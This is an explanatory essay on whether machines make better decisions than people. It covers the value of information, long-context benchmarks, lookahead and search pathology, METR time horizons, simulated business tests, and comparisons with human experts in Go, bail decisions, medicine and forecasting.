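A perfect reasoner ignores irrelevant information, so it does her no harm. False information planted by someone else need not harm her either, if she allows for the possibility that it is false. Ahmed and Salow show that a free racing tip is always worth hearing, however unreliable the tipster, as long as the listener has an estimate of how likely the horse is to win given each forecast. Information can do harm when someone trusts its source too much. If somebody secretly replaced the doctor's test with a coin toss and she kept following the results, she would treat a random half of her patients. Her patients would average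 84.5, below the 87 she could achieve with no test.

Other people may also behave differently if they know that someone is well informed. Suppose a used car is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound car is worth $1,000 to the seller and $1,200 to the buyer, and a faulty one is worth nothing to the seller and $200 to the buyer. If neither knows which it is, they can agree on a price of $600, and each gains $100 on average.

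If the buyer knows that the seller has inspected the car, she will reason that he would accept $600 only for a faulty one, so she will offer at most $200. He will keep a sound car and sell a faulty one for perhaps $100, for an average gain of $50. If he had inspected the car secretly, he could have sold a faulty one for $600, for an average gain of $300. Inspecting the car hurts him only because the buyer knows about it. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that getting the information changes nothing else.

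The theorem also depends on how people evaluate actions. In evidential decision theory, an action is good to the extent that it would be good news about the world. Suppose a psychologist predicts whether you will take only a closed box or also take a visible $1,000. She has put $1,000,000 in the box if she predicted that you would take only the box, and otherwise left it empty. Her predictions are fairly accurate, and she offers to let you look inside before you choose. Skyrms says an evidential theorist will presumably refuse, because he knows that he would take both after looking, and that this is evidence that the closed box is empty.

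So far the probabilities have been exact, but people can often give only a range. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and offers you a bet that wins $3 on heads and loses $2 on tails. The bet is worth 50 cents on average. You know nothing about whether a certain foreign company made a profit last year, so you put that probability anywhere from 0 to 1. A friend who knows both facts offers to tell you whether exactly one of the statements "the coin landed heads" and "the company made a profit" is true.

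If your friend says that both statements are true or both are false, heads is exactly as likely as a profit, so its probability could be anything from 0 to 1. It is just as uncertain if your friend says that only one is true. If you judge bets by their worst case, you will then refuse a good bet whichever answer you get, so you would have done better not to ask. Li and Zhou (2015), in *Blackwell's Informativeness Ranking with Uncertainty Averse Preferences*, prove that Blackwell's ranking still holds for most common models of such caution if people commit to a plan beforehand. Here, you would commit to taking the bet whatever your friend says.

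### How language models use long inputs

Language models benefit from a long input only if they weigh its contents correctly. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 30 models, with inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. It compared ordinary recall, which means finding a fact stated in the text, with state tracking and pattern learning. State tracking means following a series of changes, such as the positions of balls as somebody swaps the cups that cover them. Pattern learning means inferring a tendency from many examples, such as how a particular chess player usually moves.

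With inputs of 512,000 tokens, leading commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, recalled information almost perfectly. But they were often no better than simple baselines, such as guessing at random, when they had to track cups, piles of coins or orders in a market. Yen and colleagues told the models not to rely on code, which would make the cup game easy, so the models may do better in practice. The researchers also used only 50 examples for each task at this length.

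The results on pattern learning are the most relevant to Good's theorem. More games by the same chess player are free extra evidence, so a model's predictions should improve or stay the same. On these tasks, performance sometimes improved at moderate input lengths but declined at long ones. A model that ignored the extra examples would have avoided the decline.

In one of these tasks, the model reads news articles and earlier questions with their answers, then estimates the probability of an event, and Yen and colleagues calculate its Brier score. Many models barely beat the simple baselines on the forecasting tasks, which also include predicting market movements, perhaps partly because markets are hard for anyone to predict. A poor Brier score doesn't show whether a model's forecasts are badly calibrated or just uninformative.

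Models differ greatly in how well they handle long inputs. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on retrieval, reasoning, code and other tasks. Raising the maximum input length from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered the overall score by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5%, while GLM-4.7, with its reasoning turned off, lost 60.5%. Some of the loss occurred because the evaluators cut out the middle of any text that was too long for a model.

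GPT-5.2's score for retrieval fell from 88 to 47 over the same extension, but it still scored 98 at learning from examples. This seems to conflict with the findings on pattern learning in *LEAPS*. Yen and colleagues consider earlier tests of learning from examples narrower, because those tests involve only sorting items into categories.

A model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a text, as well as on the text's length. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested three models, including one called Jev that can answer only from a restricted set of options. In one test, the answer appeared in a single sentence within 4,000 to 16,000 tokens of unrelated text. All three models were least accurate when that sentence was near the middle, so restricting the possible answers did not prevent the problem.

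Long inputs can also lead models to invent facts. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Every model was less accurate at the longer length, with a median loss of 10.4 percentage points. Most were also more likely to make up answers about things that weren't in the documents. GLM 4.5 Air's rate of made-up answers rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

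Tasks with long inputs can be hard for reasons other than length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens and made them harder in other ways. Leading models did well on several of the easier versions but much worse on the harder ones. GPT-6 Astra's high score for finding passages in long conversations is therefore good evidence of recall but weak evidence of how well the model weighs what it finds.

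None of this shows that people would do better. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 26 hours to read 512,000 tokens, and would forget much of it. A model that uses a long file badly may still make a better decision than a person who has no time to read it. But the length of a model's input is a poor measure of how well informed its decisions are.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

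People also know many things they have never written down, which a machine cannot learn by reading. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, considers how to estimate the chance that a man, Jones, will live another fifteen years. An insurer might use only his age. A friend knows so much more about him that she might be unable to state it all.

Some of this knowledge is hard to put into words. A nurse may feel sure that a patient has got worse since yesterday without being able to say what she noticed. Skyrms describes a proof by Paul Graves that Good's theorem covers such cases, as long as the nurse has good reason to trust the change in her probabilities. Her impression therefore counts as information, even though it isn't in any file.

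A machine can get some of this knowledge by asking questions or using cameras. People don't always use such knowledge well, and simple statistical rules have often made better predictions than experts who knew more about the case. But missing knowledge can distort what a machine learns from written records. *From AGI to ASI* notes that watching what others do may not be enough to learn how to make decisions.

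Suppose a doctor can tell at a glance who is ill and treats only those patients. The file records who was treated and how each patient fared, but not what she saw. Treated patients average 80 points and untreated ones average 100. A machine that learned only from this file could conclude that treatment does harm. If it then sent everyone home untreated, the average for all patients would fall from 94 to 82. A million more records of the same kind would only make it more confident in its conclusion.

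## Looking further ahead

Russell also expects machines to make better decisions because they will look further ahead than people can. They already do so in chess and Go, where a program can use the rules to work out exactly what each move leads to. Outside games, a program has to estimate what will follow, and if its estimates are poor, looking further ahead can make its decisions worse.

### A choice between two actions

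To look ahead, a program needs a model, meaning anything that predicts what will follow from an action. A model can be perfect, like the rules of chess, or imperfect, like a weather simulation. The program lists its possible actions, uses the model to predict the situation after each one, and does the same from each new situation, producing a tree of possible futures. It has to stop somewhere, so it estimates the value of the situation at the end of each branch. It then works backwards from the last choices to the present. At each choice, it assumes it will take the best option and gives that option's value to the situation before the choice.

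Suppose action A gives a reward of 5 now and nothing later, while action B gives 2 now and 10 at the next step. A program that looks one step ahead compares 5 with 2 and chooses A, while one that looks two steps ahead compares 5 with 12 and chooses B. Someone deciding whether to work an extra shift or study for a qualification faces a similar choice.

If the later 10 arrives only with probability q, B is worth 2 + 10q, which is more than 5 only when q is above 0.3. The second step of lookahead therefore helps only if the program has a good enough estimate of q. Suppose q is 0.2 but the program estimates it at 0.9. It calculates that B is worth 11 and chooses it, although B is worth only 4. A program that looked one step ahead would have chosen A and received 5.

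A good value estimate can replace a deeper search. If a program has learned from experience that the situation after B is usually worth about 10, it can look one step ahead, add the estimate and still choose B. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combined value estimates with planning ahead in a simulated control task. Planning five steps ahead earned much more reward than planning one step ahead, and a safety system had to intervene less often. Planning nine steps ahead was no better than planning five.

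### Chess and Go

In a two-player game, the program works back through the tree as if its opponent will always choose the move that is worst for the program. This method is called minimax. The tree grows very quickly. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 1.8 billion ways for each side to play three moves.

Programs can skip much of this tree. If a move would let the opponent capture the queen for nothing, and the program has already found a safe alternative, it does not need to examine the opponent's other replies to that move. In the best case, this method, called alpha-beta, reduces the 1.8 billion final positions to about 86,000. *Research Re* (2024) cites studies that found that deeper search correlates strongly with better chess. These studies suggest that a program needs to look well beyond five single moves to play like a grandmaster.

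Faster hardware allowed deeper search, which was a key reason for Deep Blue's success, according to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022). Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second and scored them with a formula its makers designed largely by hand.

This approach failed in Go because a typical position has about 250 legal moves and nobody could write a good formula for who was winning halfway through a game. AlphaGo used one neural network, trained on examples, to estimate the chance of winning from each position and another to suggest moves worth examining, so it could concentrate on a few promising lines. Its successor AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then a leading conventional chess program, while examining about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

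Learned estimates replaced most of the brute-force search, but the programs still looked ahead, and they played far worse when they chose moves with the network alone. Only a theoretical agent such as AIXI could follow every possible future to its end and so need no estimates.

### Errors that build up

A chess program can predict exactly where a move will put a piece, but in most other settings any predicted step may be wrong. If each step of a ten-step plan has an independent 90% chance of going as predicted, the chance that all ten do is 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred.

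These figures exaggerate the problem for an agent that can change its plan. Such an agent can plan ten steps, take the first, observe what happened and plan again, so its forecast only has to be good enough to choose the first step well. *HaM-World* (2026) tested a planner of this kind on four simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. The planner normally looked 6 steps ahead, and the best number was between 6 and 14 on all four tasks. At 20 steps, its results on three of them were between 8.8% and 85.8% worse than at 6, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long.

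In 2015 Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis explained mathematically why a moderate planning horizon can be best. Planning further ahead lets an agent take more of the later rewards into account, but it also increases the losses caused by errors in the agent's model. More data makes the model more accurate, which reduces those losses and makes the best horizon longer. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) restates their proof and reports that their experiments showed the same pattern.

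This is partly because a longer horizon gives the agent more plans to choose from. Suppose a hundred routes to an airport all take an hour, but a navigation app's estimates are off by a few minutes in either direction. The route that looks fastest is the one the app has underestimated most. If there were only two routes, the app's estimate for the one it chose would probably be off by less.

*POMRL* (2022) found that accurate prior knowledge of how an environment behaves, like more data, reduces the loss from planning and makes a longer horizon worthwhile. This connects Russell's two reasons for his prediction, because a machine that has read more may have a better model of the world, which makes it worth looking further ahead. Extra computing power without a better model allows deeper search but may only produce more detailed mistakes.

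The best horizon can also change with the situation. A delivery company may be able to predict traffic hours ahead on a quiet motorway, but only minutes ahead near a football stadium on match day. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) developed a method that estimates how quickly errors build up around each situation and plans only as far ahead as the model can be trusted. Their program learned much more efficiently than the methods they compared it with, whether or not those used a model.

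### When deeper search makes play worse

Even with a perfect model, deeper search can lead to worse moves because the value estimates at the ends of the branches may be wrong. The computer scientist Dana Nau studied this effect, now known as search pathology, from the late 1970s. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, which first appeared in 1985, Abramson (2013) explains that deeper search makes a correct move less likely for a large class of games and ways of valuing positions.

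Suppose your opponent has ten possible replies, and you would be winning after every one of them. Suppose also that a program evaluates any single position correctly 90% of the time, and that its errors are independent. If it evaluates the present position directly, it has a 90% chance of correctly classifying it as a win. If it looks one move further, minimax classifies the position as a win only when the program evaluates all ten resulting positions as wins, which has a 35% chance of happening. With thirty replies, the chance falls to 4%.

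Abramson ran one game-playing program with two ways of valuing positions. Deeper search made its play worse when it could recognise a win only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it could recognise wins at various levels. A checkmate on the second move is certain rather than estimated, so it adds no error to the calculation.

According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nau and colleagues concluded in 2010 that the effect is strongest when players have many moves, neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and the program uses only a few distinct values, such as "win" and "loss". The second condition is mostly absent in chess, because a player who is a queen ahead is usually still ahead after the next move. The effect is uncommon in real games, but it occurs in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah. Researchers have also found it in problems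 with no opponent.

Search pathology is therefore a weak objection to lookahead in the games people play. It may be more serious in practical decisions where a small change can turn a good outcome into a bad one, as when a leaked email wrecks a merger.

### Chaos and other people

A superintelligence would still be limited in how far ahead it could forecast a chaotic system, because tiny differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold. The forecast then lasts about ten days, and measurements a thousand times more accurate would add only another ten. The atmosphere is chaotic, and meteorologists generally think that useful forecasts of each day's weather cannot extend much beyond two weeks.

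Averages are easier to predict than individual events. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but it is safe to assume that July will be warmer than January. Many long-term decisions, such as how much insulation to put in a house, depend on averages.

Exponential growth also makes long-range forecasts unreliable, even without chaos. *From AGI to ASI* warns that uncertainty about AI progress may grow so quickly that a median forecast is of little use for decisions. For example, if computing power for AI could grow anywhere from fivefold to twentyfold a year, then over ten years it could grow by a factor of anywhere from about 10 million to 10 trillion.

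Looking ahead is also harder because people respond to what an agent does. Suppose a baker makes a loaf for $2 and sells 100 a day at $4, for a profit of $200. She expects to sell 160 if she lowers the price to $3.50, which would raise her profit to $240. But if the bakery across the road lowers its price too, she may sell only 110 and make $165. So the price cut seems worthwhile if she looks one step ahead, but not if she looks a second step ahead to the other bakery's response.

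A chess program can handle such responses because the rules determine every possible reply and the opponent wants to win. The baker's rival might match her price, start selling cakes, or do nothing because he is about to retire, and more computing power would not help her predict which. If both bakeries used equally good planning software, each would also be harder to outmanoeuvre, so looking further ahead might not give either an advantage.

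### Foresight and patience

How far ahead an agent can foresee is separate from how much it cares about the future. Researchers usually represent this caring with a discount factor, γ (gamma), which multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. In the first example, if the later 10 is certain, B is worth 2 + 10γ. An agent with a γ below 0.3 will choose A even though it knows exactly what B would bring.

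Suppose two governments agree that a flood barrier will prevent $100 million of damage fifty years from now. One discounts the future by 3% a year and values this benefit at about $23 million today, while the other uses 7% and values it at about $3.4 million. If the barrier costs $10 million, it is worth building only by the first government's standards, and better forecasting would not settle their disagreement.

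An agent may pass up a distant reward because it is impatient or because it doubts that the reward will come, and an observer cannot tell which from that choice alone. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, a reward ten steps away has a weight of 0.35. If each step has a 90% chance of going as predicted, the probability that all ten do is also about 0.35.

AI researchers often use the discount factor, γ, to control planning too. They define the effective planning horizon as 1/(1 − γ), so a γ of 0.9 gives 10 steps and 0.99 gives 100. Jiang and colleagues used one discount factor to score the results and a smaller one to plan. An agent can therefore give distant rewards a lot of weight but plan over a short horizon because its model is poor.

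*Reward Tweaking* (2020) instead changes the rewards so that a program planning over a short horizon still aims for the highest total. In the first example, it would credit B with 12 immediately. In one simulated task, a standard learning program failed once its effective horizon went above 100 steps. At a horizon of 100, changing the rewards raised its average score from about 3,200 to 3,400.

Heavy discounting can also remove the benefit of gathering information, because information improves only later decisions. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared a planner that gives extra value to information with one that considers only rewards. The two behaved identically on a simulated diagnosis task when γ was 0.9. When γ was 0.99, the information-seeking planner's success rate was 7 percentage points higher on that task and 22 points higher on a task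 of choosing between uncertain gambles.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most quoted measure of how AI systems handle long tasks. METR gives skilled professionals a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each task takes them. It then gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

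METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

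The time horizon also doesn't measure depth of foresight. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. An agent can do this by changing the code, running it, reading the error message and trying again, without planning far ahead. A chess puzzle may take a person only five minutes but require them to foresee ten moves. But METR excludes tasks that are easy to split up, such as a thousand separate one-hour maths problems, so a long horizon shows that an agent can build on its earlier work.

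Recent models are too capable for METR's earlier set of tasks to measure reliably. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR considers any value above 16 hours on that set unreliable. On 20 November 2026, it published results from a new set with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

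The latest figure is about one working week for recent models including GPT-6 Astra, and it doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes these numbers to The Information. They are rough because how long people take is only estimated for most tasks in the new set. The previous version had a similar weakness, since METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

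The doubling time seems more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

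METR's tasks also leave out many of the conditions that make foresight valuable. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that, by METR's own account in its original paper, none of the tasks involved other agents and few required careful use of a limited resource. Very few penalized mistakes, and an agent has less need to foresee errors it can easily undo.

Results on real work are much lower. OpenAI's coding agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. They complete 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training but only 25% of the time at writing code to run models.

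The investor Ramez Naam used such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer. Part of this gap may come from how the tasks are timed. METR's human times come from people who are new to a project, and an insider might do the same work up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. OpenAI also warns that its staff may change which tasks they give to agents as the models improve.

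Some tasks in METR's new set call for judgement. In one, models had to design tests that METR could use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model was clearly below it a year earlier.

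*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* comes closer to measuring how much a model can work out internally. It tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write down any reasoning before they answered. Under these conditions, models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of only about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. Current models therefore seem to manage long tasks largely by writing out intermediate steps.

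### Simulated businesses

Running a business tests foresight more directly than most software tasks do. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after the seller makes them. A shopkeeper who orders too much ice cream in September may not have enough money for Christmas stock in November.

In Vending-Bench, an early test of this kind from 2025, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson gave AI agents $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried finished with about $840. But the model's worst run ended with less than the $500 it started with. Agents misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and rarely recovered afterwards. The results show that a good average can hide serious failures, though one person is too small a sample to compare the models with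 people, and the models are now old.

Later tests are longer or more complicated. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, and in a version called Arena, several agents compete, each with its own vending machine. *RetailBench* (2026) tests whether an agent running a supermarket keeps to a stable strategy.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a whole supply chain in which other agents respond to every decision. Six AI agents, each trying to maximise its own net income, run farms, roasters and shops that negotiate and trade for 90 simulated days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, with GPT-6 Astra close behind.

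This ranking compares models with one another, so it doesn't show how they would do against a human manager or how close they came to the best possible result. An agent might also earn a high income by bargaining well each day without planning for the next. Researchers could test this by running the same model again with instructions to consider only the current day's profit. Any fall in income would indicate how much its planning had added.

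*Business Arena* (2026) accepts that leading models can work coherently through long tasks, but criticizes most long tests for using a fixed world, where a correct answer exists and nothing changes while the agent works. Its own test, a marketplace built from real data, records which opportunities an agent had and which it took. Evaluators can then tell whether an agent missed a profitable sale or never had the chance to make it.

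## Measured comparisons of machine and human decisions

Most tests that use simulated businesses rank AI models against one another. To find out whether machines decide better than people, researchers have to score both by the same standard, which is easiest when everyone can agree afterwards on the right choice. Machines are far ahead in games, where such agreement is nearly always possible. Results in bail hearings, medicine, forecasting and persuasion are closer and harder to interpret.

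### Professional Go moves

A strong Go program can estimate a player's chance of winning after any move, so it can also estimate how much a mistake lowers that chance. If a player's move leaves her with a 48% chance and the program's best move would have left her with 52%, she has lost 4 percentage points. Shin, Kim and colleagues used a superhuman program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 (*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, 2023).

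Shin and colleagues found that professional Go players began to make significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. The players also made more moves that nobody had tried before, and these became associated with better play. The researchers suggest that the programs may have encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore new ones. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but the timing is consistent with this explanation.

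Because a program scored the decisions, the method can show how far people fall short of the program but cannot show that a person has outdone it. This matters little in Go, where programs beat every professional, but it would be a serious limitation in a field where nobody had established that the machine made better decisions than people.

### Experts and formulas

Psychologists compared experts with simple formulas decades before computers could play Go well. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) cites work from 1954 onwards in which statistical models predicted better than people. It cites *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a review by Grove and colleagues (2000) that combined 136 studies of health and human behaviour. In each study, professionals and a formula predicted the same thing, such as a patient's diagnosis or a student's grades.

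The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the professionals were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. The professionals did worse relative to the formulas when they had also interviewed the person, so the extra information did not help. One advantage of a formula is that it always gives the same answer for the same facts, while a psychologist's answer may change with fatigue.

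### Bail

American judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends largely on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand cases from New York City. In their main analysis, "crime" meant failing to appear in court. In their simulation, using the algorithm's risk scores reduced crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people in jail by up to about 42% without increasing crime. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whose risk scores were in the top 1%.

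These figures are hard to verify because researchers can see how defendants behave only if a judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem* explains that the released defendants are not a random sample, so an algorithm's record with them may not hold for the defendants who were not released.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss their court dates. An algorithm would also release 80 people, but it would jail ten whom the judge released and release ten whom the judge jailed. Six of the ten it would jail missed court, which leaves six among the 70 people both would release. Nobody knows how many of the ten people whom only the algorithm would release would have missed court. The algorithm's total would be 8 if two of them had and 14 if eight had, compared with the judge's 12. The judge may have jailed them because of something not in the file, such as a threat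 made in the courtroom.

Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges to avoid part of this problem. Suppose cases reach judges more or less at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a strict one releases 80. Researchers can let the algorithm choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. They know how the remaining 80 behaved because the lenient judge released all of them. The 25% and 42% figures come from a different simulation, in which the algorithm could also release people whom the judges had jailed. The researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved, so both figures are less certain than the comparison between judges.

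Judges may also worry more about violence than about missed court dates, or want to avoid racial inequity. An algorithm scored only on missed dates could then look better simply because it was scored on one aim while the judges were balancing several. Kleinberg and colleagues checked both concerns and found that, in their simulation, the algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities. But they could not check every aim a judge might have, such as keeping a single parent at home.

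### Doctors and language models

As with defendants, nobody sees what would have happened to a real patient under a different treatment. Most trials of language models in medicine therefore use written cases or actors playing patients, and experts mark the answers.

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025) compared 20 primary care doctors with AMIE, a Google language model for diagnosis. Actors playing patients in 159 scenarios consulted both by text, without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 criteria. The text format probably helped AMIE, since doctors normally see and hear their patients.

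*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025) tested how 92 doctors would manage five cases based on real patients. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only their usual resources, but took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it. In a trial on diagnosis that Goh's group published in 2024, access to GPT-4 raised doctors' median score only from 74% to 76%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors without it, so the doctors with access evidently did not use much of what it could have told them.

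In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models working alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used any other source they liked. A model's score when it works alone can therefore be a poor guide to the decisions people will make with it.

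All these trials used models that are now several generations old, so current models would probably do better alone. It is less clear that people would benefit more from using them. The written cases also made the task easier, because someone had already chosen which facts to include.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that machines can be far better than people at most things. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to "act against their own self-interest".

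"AI as Normal Technology" argues that machines dominate chess because it rewards very fast calculation, which most real tasks do not require. It also argues that in many other fields most of the remaining error is irreducible, meaning that it comes from chance and no forecaster could avoid it. If trained people are already close to that limit, a machine has little room to do better.

A machine may have little room to improve on a human forecaster. Suppose each of many events has a 70% chance of happening, and no available evidence could improve on that figure. A forecaster who always says 0.7 would get the best possible average Brier score, 0.21 (lower is better). A person who always says 0.6 would average 0.22, so no machine could improve on that person's average by more than 0.01.

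The prediction is not completely precise. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how much to allow for minor human limitations, such as poor calibration in forecasting and limited patience in persuasion. The word "meaningfully" is also somewhat open to interpretation.

### Forecasting

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events accurately. In October 2025, they were still more accurate than the best language models, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?* On their benchmark, ForecastBench, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101, where lower is better.

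Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute, the organisation behind the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It named a system from the company Cassi AI as the best of them. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. If the system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 41% of the time.

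Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, and that the forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Superforecasters normally work in teams, which research has found to be more accurate. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is a good one, especially since Narayanan and Kapoor mention teams in their prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute itself says its statistical method for comparing old human forecasts with new AI ones becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

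Copying is also a problem, because about half the questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and forecasters could see the current market estimate. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined all 527 human and AI entrants up to 11 August. Of those with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. If two forecasters both stay near the market price, a tie between them is weak evidence about the judgment of either.

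Live tournaments avoid the problem of an out-of-date human baseline. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that hundreds of entrants answered questions such as how much Brent crude oil would cost. The scoring rewarded entrants whose forecasts were closest to the truth for longest, which probably favours AI systems because people tire of updating their forecasts. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimated that the work took him less than 150 hours and cost a couple of thousand dollars.

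The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company calls such tournament successes "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

The closest test of the prediction is a series of matches in which Metaculus compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best bots. Both teams answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. The score is zero if they do equally well and negative if the bots do worse:

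| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' latest lead was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Choosing the bots carefully also mattered, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

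By December 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting still held, but only narrowly. Machines had not meaningfully outperformed a team of trained people, though they had closed almost the whole gap in about a year. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A minister who has to decide this afternoon may therefore be better off with the machine even if the two are equally accurate.

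A tie between people and machines could mean that people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict, or that machines are about to overtake them. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study, coauthored by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sport and 6% for film revenues. Reeves takes this as a sign that there is little room for improvement. The essay argues in reply that sports leagues deliberately keep their games hard to predict, so even a large gain in skill produces a small gain in accuracy. It gives a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at forecasting.

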